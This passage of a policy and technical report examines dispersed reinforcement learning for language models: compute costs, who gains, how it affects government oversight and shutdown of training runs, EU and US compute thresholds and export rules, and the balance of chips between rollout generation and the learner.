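Both comparisons are generous. The Folding@home figure assumes peak speed throughout, while Epoch AI assumes that large data centres run at 30% of peak. At 30%, Folding@home would do about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations in a hundred days. Kimi K2's pretraining took about 3 × 10²⁴, using the standard rule of six calculations per active weight per token, so the largest volunteer project in history could have done two such runs. Bitcoin attracted so much money because miners earn coins they can sell, so an AI network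 would have to offer comparable rewards. It would also have to start again with different hardware, because Bitcoin's specialised chips can't train models.

The runs of 2026 show little sign that the gap is closing. Covenant-72B, which was already in training when Epoch AI made its estimate, used about 160 chips. According to Cursor, Grok 4.5 used over 600 times as many. The permissionless RL runs since INTELLECT-2 have used smaller models than it did.

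### Who gains

Dispersal mainly helps companies that can spend between a few million and a hundred million dollars on a model. They could already download a good base model, and now they can train it on whatever chips they can rent that month. This has brought Cursor and Cognition near enough to the closed laboratories to sell competitive coding products. Neither company could have reached that point by pretraining a trillion-weight model on scattered chips.

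Companies with less money can buy RL as a service. Applied Compute offers RL on Kimi K3 to customers, who don't need their own learner cluster or rollout sites. On one long coding task, Feng and Bertoncini found that 50 steps within a day brought Kimi K3 to the level that a model of about 300 billion weights had taken several days to reach. A larger model costs more per step, but if it needs fewer steps, the whole run may cost little more. Applied Compute has not published prices or a matched comparison, so this evidence is only suggestive.

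Individuals and university groups gain mostly with small models. In *AuroraRL*'s test, an 8-billion-weight model took about a minute per update on chips that cost $15.88 an hour in total, so 800 updates would cost about $220. An individual could not realistically train Kimi K3. One rollout replica of it runs well on 16 B300 chips, which at $5.30 an hour each would cost $61,000 a month, not counting the learner.

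## Arguments about concentration and oversight that assumed one large site

Two arguments in AI policy are based on training at giant sites. One is that governments can oversee frontier training (the training of the most capable models) because it happens at a few huge sites owned by a few companies. The other is that those companies will gain too much power. Both arguments depend on frontier training being expensive and rare. If dispersed RL made it cheap and common, concentration of power would be less of a worry, but oversight would be harder.

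### Finding and stopping a training run

The argument that frontier AI training is easy to oversee assumes that a frontier model needs an enormous number of chips at one site. Such a site draws as much electricity as a city, so it is hard to hide, and it costs billions of dollars, so few companies can own one. A government that wants to regulate frontier training therefore knows where to look and whom to contact. For these reasons, Kryś and colleagues call centralised computing an attractive lever for AI governance.

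Developers had begun to move beyond the single site before dispersed RL. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that clusters of more than 100,000 chips are now outgrowing single data centres because of limits on power and cooling. RL allows more dispersal, because most of a run's chips can sit in small, distant sites. The learner still has to be in one place, though, and it is hard to miss at perhaps 400 MW for a 2 GW run.

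Rollout sites are much less conspicuous than pretraining sites. In March 2025, *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, argued that governments could still keep track of split training runs because each data centre would be too big to keep secret and the cables between them would need large construction projects. Both points hold for pretraining, but they are weak for rollouts, which an ordinary data centre can generate and an ordinary leased link can carry. The article itself warned that a shift to RL might remove the need for large facilities and new cables.

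Monitoring large sites was never enough to track all of the world's AI computing power, because more than half of it is outside the large sites that Epoch AI tracks. A commercially important model also doesn't always need a large site. About 19,000 H100s could have done Cursor's share of the work on Composer 2.5 in two months, and they would draw about 32 MW, a small fraction of what the largest campuses use.

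The argument from cost and ownership holds up better. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, told Transformer that fears about split training were overstated. Only around a dozen companies own data centres that could supply a frontier run, even if the run uses several locations. Governments can track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies already collect data on what their customers use. Dispersed RL changes none of this, since a run needs as many chips at ten sites as at one. Renting remote generation also adds a company that knows about the run. Fireworks AI, for example, had to load new weights for Composer 2 every few minutes, so it almost certainly knew the job was training.

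In July 2025, Kryś and colleagues thought that work on checking cloud companies' customers, and on monitoring what those customers run, was moving too slowly. They also expected a training run split among several providers to be hard to recognise unless the providers shared information.

Their other concern was "shutdownability", a government's ability to stop the training or use of a dangerous model. Dispersed RL with one learner keeps an obvious point of intervention, because the policy stops improving when the learner stops. That was true even of INTELLECT-2, because Prime Intellect controlled its only learner. But stopping the learner doesn't prevent use of the model, because every rollout site holds a complete copy. A network with no coordinator would be even harder to shut down, since there might be nobody to hold accountable, though no project had fully reached that state by mid-2025.

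In December 2025, Epoch AI noted that many proposals for monitoring AI work only if training over the internet stays far behind the frontier, which it expects for the rest of this decade. But a model trained that way could still be powerful. The largest pretraining runs over the internet had used up to 6 × 10²³ calculations, and Epoch AI thought that networks might manage 50 to 5,000 times more. The low end, 3 × 10²⁵, is above the level at which European law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. Rules that governments enforce only at large data centres would miss such a model.

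### Whether power stays with a few companies

The worry about concentration is that if more computing makes better models, and few companies can afford it, those companies will control the best models and whatever economic and political power comes with them.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 409* (Clark, April 2025) that much AI policy assumes a very small number of organisations can each assemble huge amounts of computing. He suggested that decentralised training could change this. If models like INTELLECT-2 turned out to be good and economically valuable, "loose federations of organizations" might join that small group by pooling their chips.

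His technical forecast held up well. He predicted a decentralised run of 70 to 100 billion weights by December 2025, and Covenant-72B was in training by then. Its participants are a fair example of a loose federation. The condition about economic value has held up less well. INTELLECT-2 barely improved on its starting model, and Cursor and Cognition, the newcomers that did build competitive products, were ordinary companies renting chips from other companies.

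Kryś and colleagues were less hopeful about runs with a single owner. They expected distributed training to help the leading companies get around energy limits and so reinforce their dominance. They also noted that large companies can quickly adopt any method that volunteers invent. Dispersed RL is as open to a company with a million chips as it was to Cursor.

Dispersed RL lets more organizations post-train models, or improve them after pretraining, but it doesn't spread ownership of chips or base models. Cognition still builds its best models on Moonshot AI's, and Cursor got its own base model only through SpaceX, which owns a giant campus and has since bought Cursor.

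This should ease concerns about market power somewhat, because customers can choose among more good coding models, and Cognition sells SWE-2 for much less than the best closed models. It should do very little to ease concerns about who first controls a far more powerful system, because the newcomers are still behind the leading developers.

Kryś and colleagues also suggest that owners of private records, such as conversations or readings from cars, might let a model train on them if the data never had to leave their machines. Dispersed RL doesn't keep the data there, because each site sends its rollouts back to the learner as readable text, including any private material from the task. Methods in which each site computes its own weight updates fit the idea better.

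Wider access also gives regulators more companies to deal with. Kryś and colleagues suggest judging decentralised AI by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could already cause with other tools. They think governments may not need to intervene if decentralised AI lags well behind the frontier and defences improve in time.

### How compute thresholds treat reinforcement learning

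Some laws identify risky models by the total computing used to train them, counted in floating-point operations (single calculations with decimal numbers). Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it with adequate cybersecurity. As RL grows, which models cross the threshold could increasingly depend on whether generating rollouts counts towards the total.

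In the EU, compute used for RL rollouts almost certainly counts as training compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to count all the compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, including compute used to generate non-public training data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The passage doesn't mention RL, but rollouts fit the description. On this reading, even the groups of rollouts that INTELLECT-2's learner discarded would count.

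Developers can leave out compute used for tests that only measure the model, failed experiments and training a separate reward model. The Commission generally treats a model that can produce language as general-purpose, with lighter duties than a model with systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²³ operations. Only compute that directly contributes to weight updates counts toward this lower threshold, a narrower definition that seems to exclude rollout generation. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

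Counting operations gives a very different result from counting chips. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, using 8,000 to generate rollouts and the other 2,000 as the learner. Generating chips spend most of their time waiting for memory, so suppose they reach 3% of their peak speed and the learner reaches 36%. The Commission's formula multiplies the number of chips, the time, the peak speed (989 trillion operations a second for an H100) and the share of that peak achieved. Under these assumptions, generation uses 80% of the chips but accounts for 25% of the operations.

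| | Chips | Share of peak speed | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | 2,000 | 36% | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Generation | 8,000 | 3% | 0.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Total | 10,000 | | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

Generation takes 80% of the chip-hours but performs only 25% of the operations. A developer that applied the learner's 36% utilization to every chip would estimate 9.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which is nearly four times the actual total and close to the systemic-risk threshold. The European Commission allows an error of 30%, so developers of large RL runs need to measure the generation and learner chips separately.

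The location of the chips makes no difference under the EU AI Act. A rollout generated in Malaysia counts the same as one generated beside the learner, and the Act applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. If several organisations build a model together, the coordinator is usually responsible, though the Commission decides case by case. For INTELLECT-2, that would probably be Prime Intellect. Responsibility would be harder to assign in a network with no coordinator.

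Under a separate test, a company that starts from someone else's model generally becomes responsible for the result if its own training used more than a third as much compute as the original model. Cursor easily exceeds that with Composer 2.5, since its own training used nearly six times as much compute as the base models. If Kimi K2's 3 × 10²⁴ operations are about 7.5% of the total, the total is around 4 × 10²⁵, four times the systemic-risk threshold. That figure is rough, partly because Cursor's published shares may measure chip time rather than operations.

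Cursor trains on customer sessions, so the same computation answers a paying user and produces a rollout. The guidelines don't settle whether that computation counts toward the training total. The Commission treats development after release as part of the same model's life, so a strict reading could add the computation from a good deal of the product's everyday traffic.

In the United States, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, has a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Unlike the EU guidelines, it explicitly mentions RL. Developers have to count the compute for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modification they make to an earlier model. The definition doesn't distinguish generating rollouts from learning from them, or mention location. By the same rough estimate, Composer 2.5 would fall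 below this threshold. The model that became Grok 4.5, with about ten times the total compute, would be above it.

Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU rules by evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. These powers work through a company's records and its access to customers, so spreading a run over many sites barely affects them. Their weak point is that developers estimate their own training compute.

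### Runs that cross borders

American export controls concern who gets to use the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs these controls, confirmed in guidance on 31 May 2026 that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that this resolved an ambiguity left by the withdrawal of an earlier rule. The guidance covered shipping chips to a company, but a company can also rent computing power in someone else's data centre.

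*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a rule on renting compute that took effect on 19 November 2026. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores about 15,800 (989 × 16), so the limit is about 760 H100s.

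Those chips would draw about 1.3 MW, a tiny fraction of what a frontier campus draws. The limit would apply to many useful rollout sites as well as learners, since DeepSeek's smallest unit for running DeepSeek-V3 has 320 chips.

The rule's limit also applies to groups of "linked" data centres, which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Dispersed RL seems to fit this definition, because its sites work on one job and hold copies of the same weights. The details may change, since public comment is open until 19 January 2027 and Morrison Foerster considers the threshold and the method of adding up sites key issues for comment.

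The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is aimed at computing power for "training or running" advanced models, so it covers both generating rollouts and updating weights, whichever counts as training. Data centres must investigate who their customers are, including indirect owners. This is a limited version of the customer checks that Kryś and colleagues wanted, though it concerns ownership and not what each customer runs. Data centres that already supply significant compute to the affected companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

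The rule also affects American developers. It requires licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts qualifying companies with American headquarters if the exporter reports the shipment. ZenML lists Malaysia among the countries where Cognition trained SWE-1.7.

BIS also formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including a special export category for the weights of certain AI models. The government never enforced the rule. If it had, the category could have greatly affected dispersed RL, because a run with rollout sites abroad sends new weights across a border after nearly every update.

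The rule may also affect concentration in the United States. Moonshot AI has its headquarters in China, so a data centre abroad would need a licence to keep renting it a large cluster of American chips. If losing that capacity slowed Moonshot's releases, Cognition and other companies that build on its models could fall further behind those that pretrain their own.

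## Whether reinforcement learning will stay dominated by generation

A developer that builds rollout sites in several regions is betting that generation will keep needing most of the chips. If the learner's share of the work grew, the developer would need a bigger central cluster, and some of the chips at the regional sites would sit idle.

### Changing the terms one at a time

The balance rule for dividing chips between generating and learning shows how easily that could happen. In the rule's example, a chip could generate 1,000 tokens a second or train on 4,000, the learner used every rollout once, and the model read very little text from tools, so generation took 80% of the chips.

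| Change | Generating to learner chips | Generation share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Generation is four times faster | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Learner makes four passes over each rollout | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Both of these | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Learner discards three-quarters of rollouts | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Longer tasks halve generation speed | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| Longer tasks halve generation speed and add one token of tool output per generated token | 4 to 1 | 80% |

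Either quadrupling the speed of generation or training four times on each rollout would cut generation's share from 80% to 50%. For a 2 GW run, the learner site would then grow from 400 MW to 1 GW, about the size of today's largest campuses. Both changes are plausible. Cognition made generation two to three times faster mainly by switching to a 4-bit format, and according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), PPO typically makes 3 to 10 passes over each batch.

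The terms multiply, so opposite changes can cancel out. If generation became four times faster but the learner discarded three-quarters of the rollouts, generation's share would stay at 80%.

### Shares measured in 2026

The largest run with published chip counts is close to the example. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* describes an RL job on 4,864 GB300 chips, of which 4,096 (84%) generated samples and 768 ran the learner. Microsoft had pretrained the same trillion-weight model on about 8,000 GB200 chips, so the learner used about a tenth as many chips as pretraining.

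Measurements on small models vary much more. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which rollouts took 70%, 85% and over 90% of each training step. In its own tests, based on production requests with fairly short answers, rollouts took 49% of each step, or 58% when the model reasoned at length. At the high end, *Neos* (2026) reports 80 to 90 minutes of rollouts and about 6 minutes of optimisation per update for a model that searches and reasons about images.

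In *RollArt*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that, contrary to the usual view, generation does not overwhelmingly dominate training on tasks with tools. They timed Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, as it learned to fix code on 32 chips. Generating text took 54% of each six-minute step, weight updates 23%, and starting the sandboxes 15%. Generation still took 70% of the combined time for generation and weight updates.

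*PEARL* (2026) implies a much higher generation share for the same model on the same benchmark. Rollouts took 81.8% of the run's time even though they had four times as many chips as training. If training took the rest, a balanced run would need about 18 generating chips for every training chip, a share of 95%. That share includes time spent waiting for tools, which probably explains part of the gap. Still, the difference between 70% and 95% means a developer can't safely take its own share from someone else's paper, even one that uses the same model and benchmark.

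### Methods that give the learner more to do

Most developers use each rollout once. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes RL for language models as almost entirely dependent on fresh rollouts, and finds that reusing old ones often makes learning unstable. Tian, Su and colleagues (2026), in *ReFlow*, confirmed that simply replaying a fixed fraction of old rollouts slowed learning and gave a worse model. They then let old rollouts fill at most half of each batch, gave them half the usual weight, and excluded those more than one version old. Throughput rose by up to 2.06 times, with similar rewards. When old rollouts fill half of each batch, the learner needs half as many new ones, which would lower generation's share in the example from 80% to 67%.

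A dispersed run would have less room to reuse rollouts, because they are often several updates old when they first arrive. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2026) also limits the age of the rollouts it reuses. Its method keeps every fresh rollout in the batch and adds old ones with large advantages, so the learner does more computation per step. The method beat plain GRPO on five maths benchmarks at three model sizes.

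A second shift is the return of the value model, the reward-predicting model that PPO uses and GRPO dropped. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that generates only one rollout per task, so that fast rollouts don't wait for the slowest in their group. Without a group average to compare against, the method needs a value model, which it updates twice for every update of the policy. On SWE-Bench Verified, a coding test, a 30-billion-weight model trained this way scored 29.8%, compared with 27.0% for GRPO with the same correction for stale rollouts. Z.ai also used the method to train the much larger GLM-5.2.

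Running a model forward through a text takes about one unit of work, and training on the text takes about three. Two updates of a value model as large as the policy would add six units to the policy's three, tripling the learner's work and reducing generation's share in the example to 57%. The true fall would be smaller, because Hou and colleagues train only part of the value model.

Other researchers are trying to avoid that overhead. *SAPO* (2026) puts the policy and the value estimates in one model. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses no value estimates and instead compares each reward with the batch average. A 30-billion-weight model trained this way averaged 67.1% on three maths benchmarks, against 60.3% for GRPO after the same number of rollouts, although its rollouts were about eight updates old and GRPO's about one. The learner uses each rollout at most once, so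 the generation share stays high.

Training on a teacher's corrections adds less work. Cursor gave Composer 2.5 hints about particular mistakes because one bad tool call among hundreds hardly changes the final reward. Even if the learner reran every rollout in full with a hint added, the extra unit of work would lower generation's share only to 75%. Cursor corrects only the problematic turns, so the share should fall by much less.

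Kuaishou's *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a larger addition to the learner's work. Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, runs each rollout through its mixture-of-experts model eight times and averages the probabilities, because a single run gives noisy values. If one of the eight also serves as the forward run that training needs, the learner's work rises from three units to ten, and generation's share falls to 55%.

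Speeding up generation also reduces its share of the total. For SWE-2, Cognition trained a draft model, a small model that proposes several tokens at once for the large one to check in a single run. The draft model, low-precision software and better scheduling together kept throughput close to that of the much smaller SWE-1.7. In the example, such gains can't push generation's share below 25%, the level it would reach if generating chips calculated as efficiently as learner chips.

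Supervised stages, in which a model learns from fixed text, need no rollouts. Cognition first added one with SWE-2 Flash, though its figures don't separate that stage's effect from that of RL. If supervised training took a fifth of all computing after pretraining, and generation took 80% of the computing within RL, generation would take 64% of the post-pretraining total.

Microsoft AI interrupted its long RL run for supervised training when training collapsed or a better base model became available. It used about a million successful rollouts it had already generated to train a model that had not yet been through RL, then resumed RL. This recovered the progress without generating those rollouts again.

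### Methods that give the generating chips more to do

Generating more rollouts per task doesn't by itself raise generation's share of the compute, because the learner has to process the extra rollouts too. The share rises when the learner discards some of them. Microsoft AI generates 16 trial rollouts for a problem and continues only if between 5% and 80% of them are correct. It then generates 128 more and drops the problem if the success rate is outside 10% to 80%.

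Suppose four of eight problems pass the trial and three of those pass the second test. Microsoft would generate 640 rollouts and train on 384, or 60%, and generation's share in the example would be 87%. Without the trial, it would generate 1,024 rollouts to get the same 384, and generation's share would be 91%. The trial therefore reduces generation work, but the filtering as a whole still adds to it.

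A faster learner also raises generation's share. A coding agent may start helper agents or drop parts of its history, so one task can produce several texts with the same beginning. Kuaishou's learner processes the shared beginning once and then each branch, which made training up to 6.2 times faster. In the example, a gain that large would raise the share to 96%, more than offsetting the eight runs per rollout.

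Longer tasks could raise or lower generation's share of the work. Long rollouts take up more chip memory, so each chip can generate fewer at once. The policy also changes more before each rollout finishes. The training method in *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) ignores tokens whose probabilities have changed too much, so more of the generated text goes unused. But the learner also has to process the tool output in every rollout, which adds to its work.

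Tool-heavy tasks also change which chips suit generation. If an agent takes 50 turns and each adds 2,000 tokens, reprocessing the whole history at every turn would mean processing about 2.5 million tokens for a 100,000-token rollout. Microsoft AI avoids 97 to 98% of this by keeping earlier text in memory, but the new tool output still needs processing, and the speed of that step depends on how fast the chips calculate. Gao and colleagues compared two H800 chips with six H20s, which cost about the same in total. The H20s were faster by up to about half on tasks with long reasoning, but the H800s were faster by a similar margin on a game with many turns. Long agent tasks could therefore weaken the case for filling rollout sites with cheap chips.

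Grading by another model adds work that can be done anywhere. If a grader wrote one token for every two in the rollout, at the same speed, six chips would be generating for every learner chip, or 86% of the total. In practice, it is hard to keep the graders busy. Gao and colleagues reserved four chips for a grading model and found them in use only 7.4% of the time. Moving the grader to a shared cloud service that charges only for use raised utilization to 88% in their main tests.

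Developers also use models to write the tasks. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. For some of these, an agent deleted a feature from a working program and the policy had to rebuild it. Kuaishou assembled more than 100,000 RL tasks and had a leading closed model attempt and check them to remove the easy ones. Task writing is easier to spread across sites than RL itself, because the model that writes the tasks doesn't need new weights every few minutes.

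Sandboxes run on ordinary processors, so they mostly add waiting time rather than work for the AI chips. Gao and colleagues found that some sandboxes failed to start in about one step in ten, and that a six-minute step then took eight and a half minutes. Much of the delay came from many sandboxes downloading their software at once. The sandboxes can be far from the learner, and each site can keep its own copy of the software.

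### What could stop rollouts leaving the learner's site

The generation share measures how much work could in principle leave the learner's site, but some designs with a high share still need every chip in one place. In *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), the same chips generate rollouts until enough have finished, then pause new requests and update the weights. This is about twice as fast as synchronous RL and uses fewer chips than two separate pools. Tian and colleagues' system moves chips between generating and learning in 6 to 9 seconds as the need changes. Both approaches use a single cluster efficiently, but they depend on chips joining the learner for a few minutes at a time, which a chip on another continent can't do.

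Dense updates, which change most of the stored weights, could still make a run with two separate pools harder to spread across sites. Each site would need a full snapshot for every update, and sending a trillion weights in bf16 takes nearly half an hour at 10 Gbps but under 3 minutes at 100 Gbps. Dense updates would therefore exclude poorly connected sites long before they stopped a company with fast links.

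There is little sign of this yet. Microsoft AI, Hou and colleagues and the FlashREINFORCE team all trained their policies at learning rates of about one millionth, which keeps updates sparse. Hou and colleagues trained their value model at a learning rate five times higher, but that model can stay with the learner. Microsoft's supervised stages used learning rates up to 17 times higher than its RL. Rollout sites would need a full snapshot after each supervised stage, but only occasionally.

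Less tolerance for stale rollouts would be more serious. Suppose the learner updates every 4 minutes, a rollout takes 2 minutes, and new weights take 3 minutes to reach a distant site. A rollout that starts there when the weights arrive is two updates old when the learner uses it, while one generated beside the learner would be one update old. A limit of one version, like Tian and colleagues', would therefore rule out the distant site. Cutting the transfer to one minute would bring the site's rollouts back within the limit. A 3-minute transfer hardly matters for rollouts that take hours.

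Microsoft AI allows much more lag. It sends out new weights after every five updates and discards rollouts more than eight versions (40 updates) old. It also lowered the learning rate by 10% when it began allowing longer rollouts, because rollouts on the hardest problems took longest and were the most out of date when they finished.

Models could also outgrow small sites, but they are far from doing so. The 72-trillion-weight model in Epoch AI's 10 GW design would take up 36 TB in a 4-bit format and need at least 17 servers with eight B300 chips each. That is far more than a volunteer could afford, but the servers would draw less than a megawatt in total.

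Finally, the learner could need more information about each rollout. Microsoft, like Cognition, excludes unlikely tokens during generation. It also sends the learner a record of which ones it excluded, so that the learner can leave them out too. The model's vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens, so a record with one bit for each would take 25 kilobytes per generated token, 26 times the size of Kimi K2's router record. Listing only the allowed tokens would usually take far less, because the model is normally choosing between a few, and a choice like this can decide whether a method works over a slow link.

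### Epoch AI's warning

Fireworks AI, which sells remote generation, expects RL to keep suiting scattered clusters. NVIDIA (2026) is also building for scattered capacity, with software that sends weight deltas to rollout workers and reroutes requests when one fails. Epoch AI calls the current trend towards RL and synthetic data "decidedly friendly" to decentralised training, but warns that a new advance could favour central clusters instead.

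So far, the methods published in 2026 don't support the warning. Replay, value models and extra passes all add to the learner's computation, but none of them needs a fast link between the learner and the generating chips. Shared-chip designs do need one site, but they save hardware without improving the model, so a company with chips in several places can ignore them. The closest case to Epoch AI's scenario is a large teacher that has to send its full list of token probabilities for every token. Kuaishou's teachers send less data by returning only the probability of the token that the policy chose.

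Dispersal is riskier for a developer that fixes its hardware around today's share of chips used for generation. Suppose it has 2,000 learner chips in one cluster and 8,000 generating chips elsewhere, and a better training method then lowers the ideal generating share from 80% to 50%. The 2,000 learner chips can now keep only 2,000 generating chips busy, so the run can't use the other 6,000. A rival with all 10,000 chips on one campus could put 5,000 in the learner and train 2.5 times as fast. The first developer could use its spare chips to serve customers or write synthetic tasks. It could also split the learner across sites, but researchers have so far tested this in RL only on small models.
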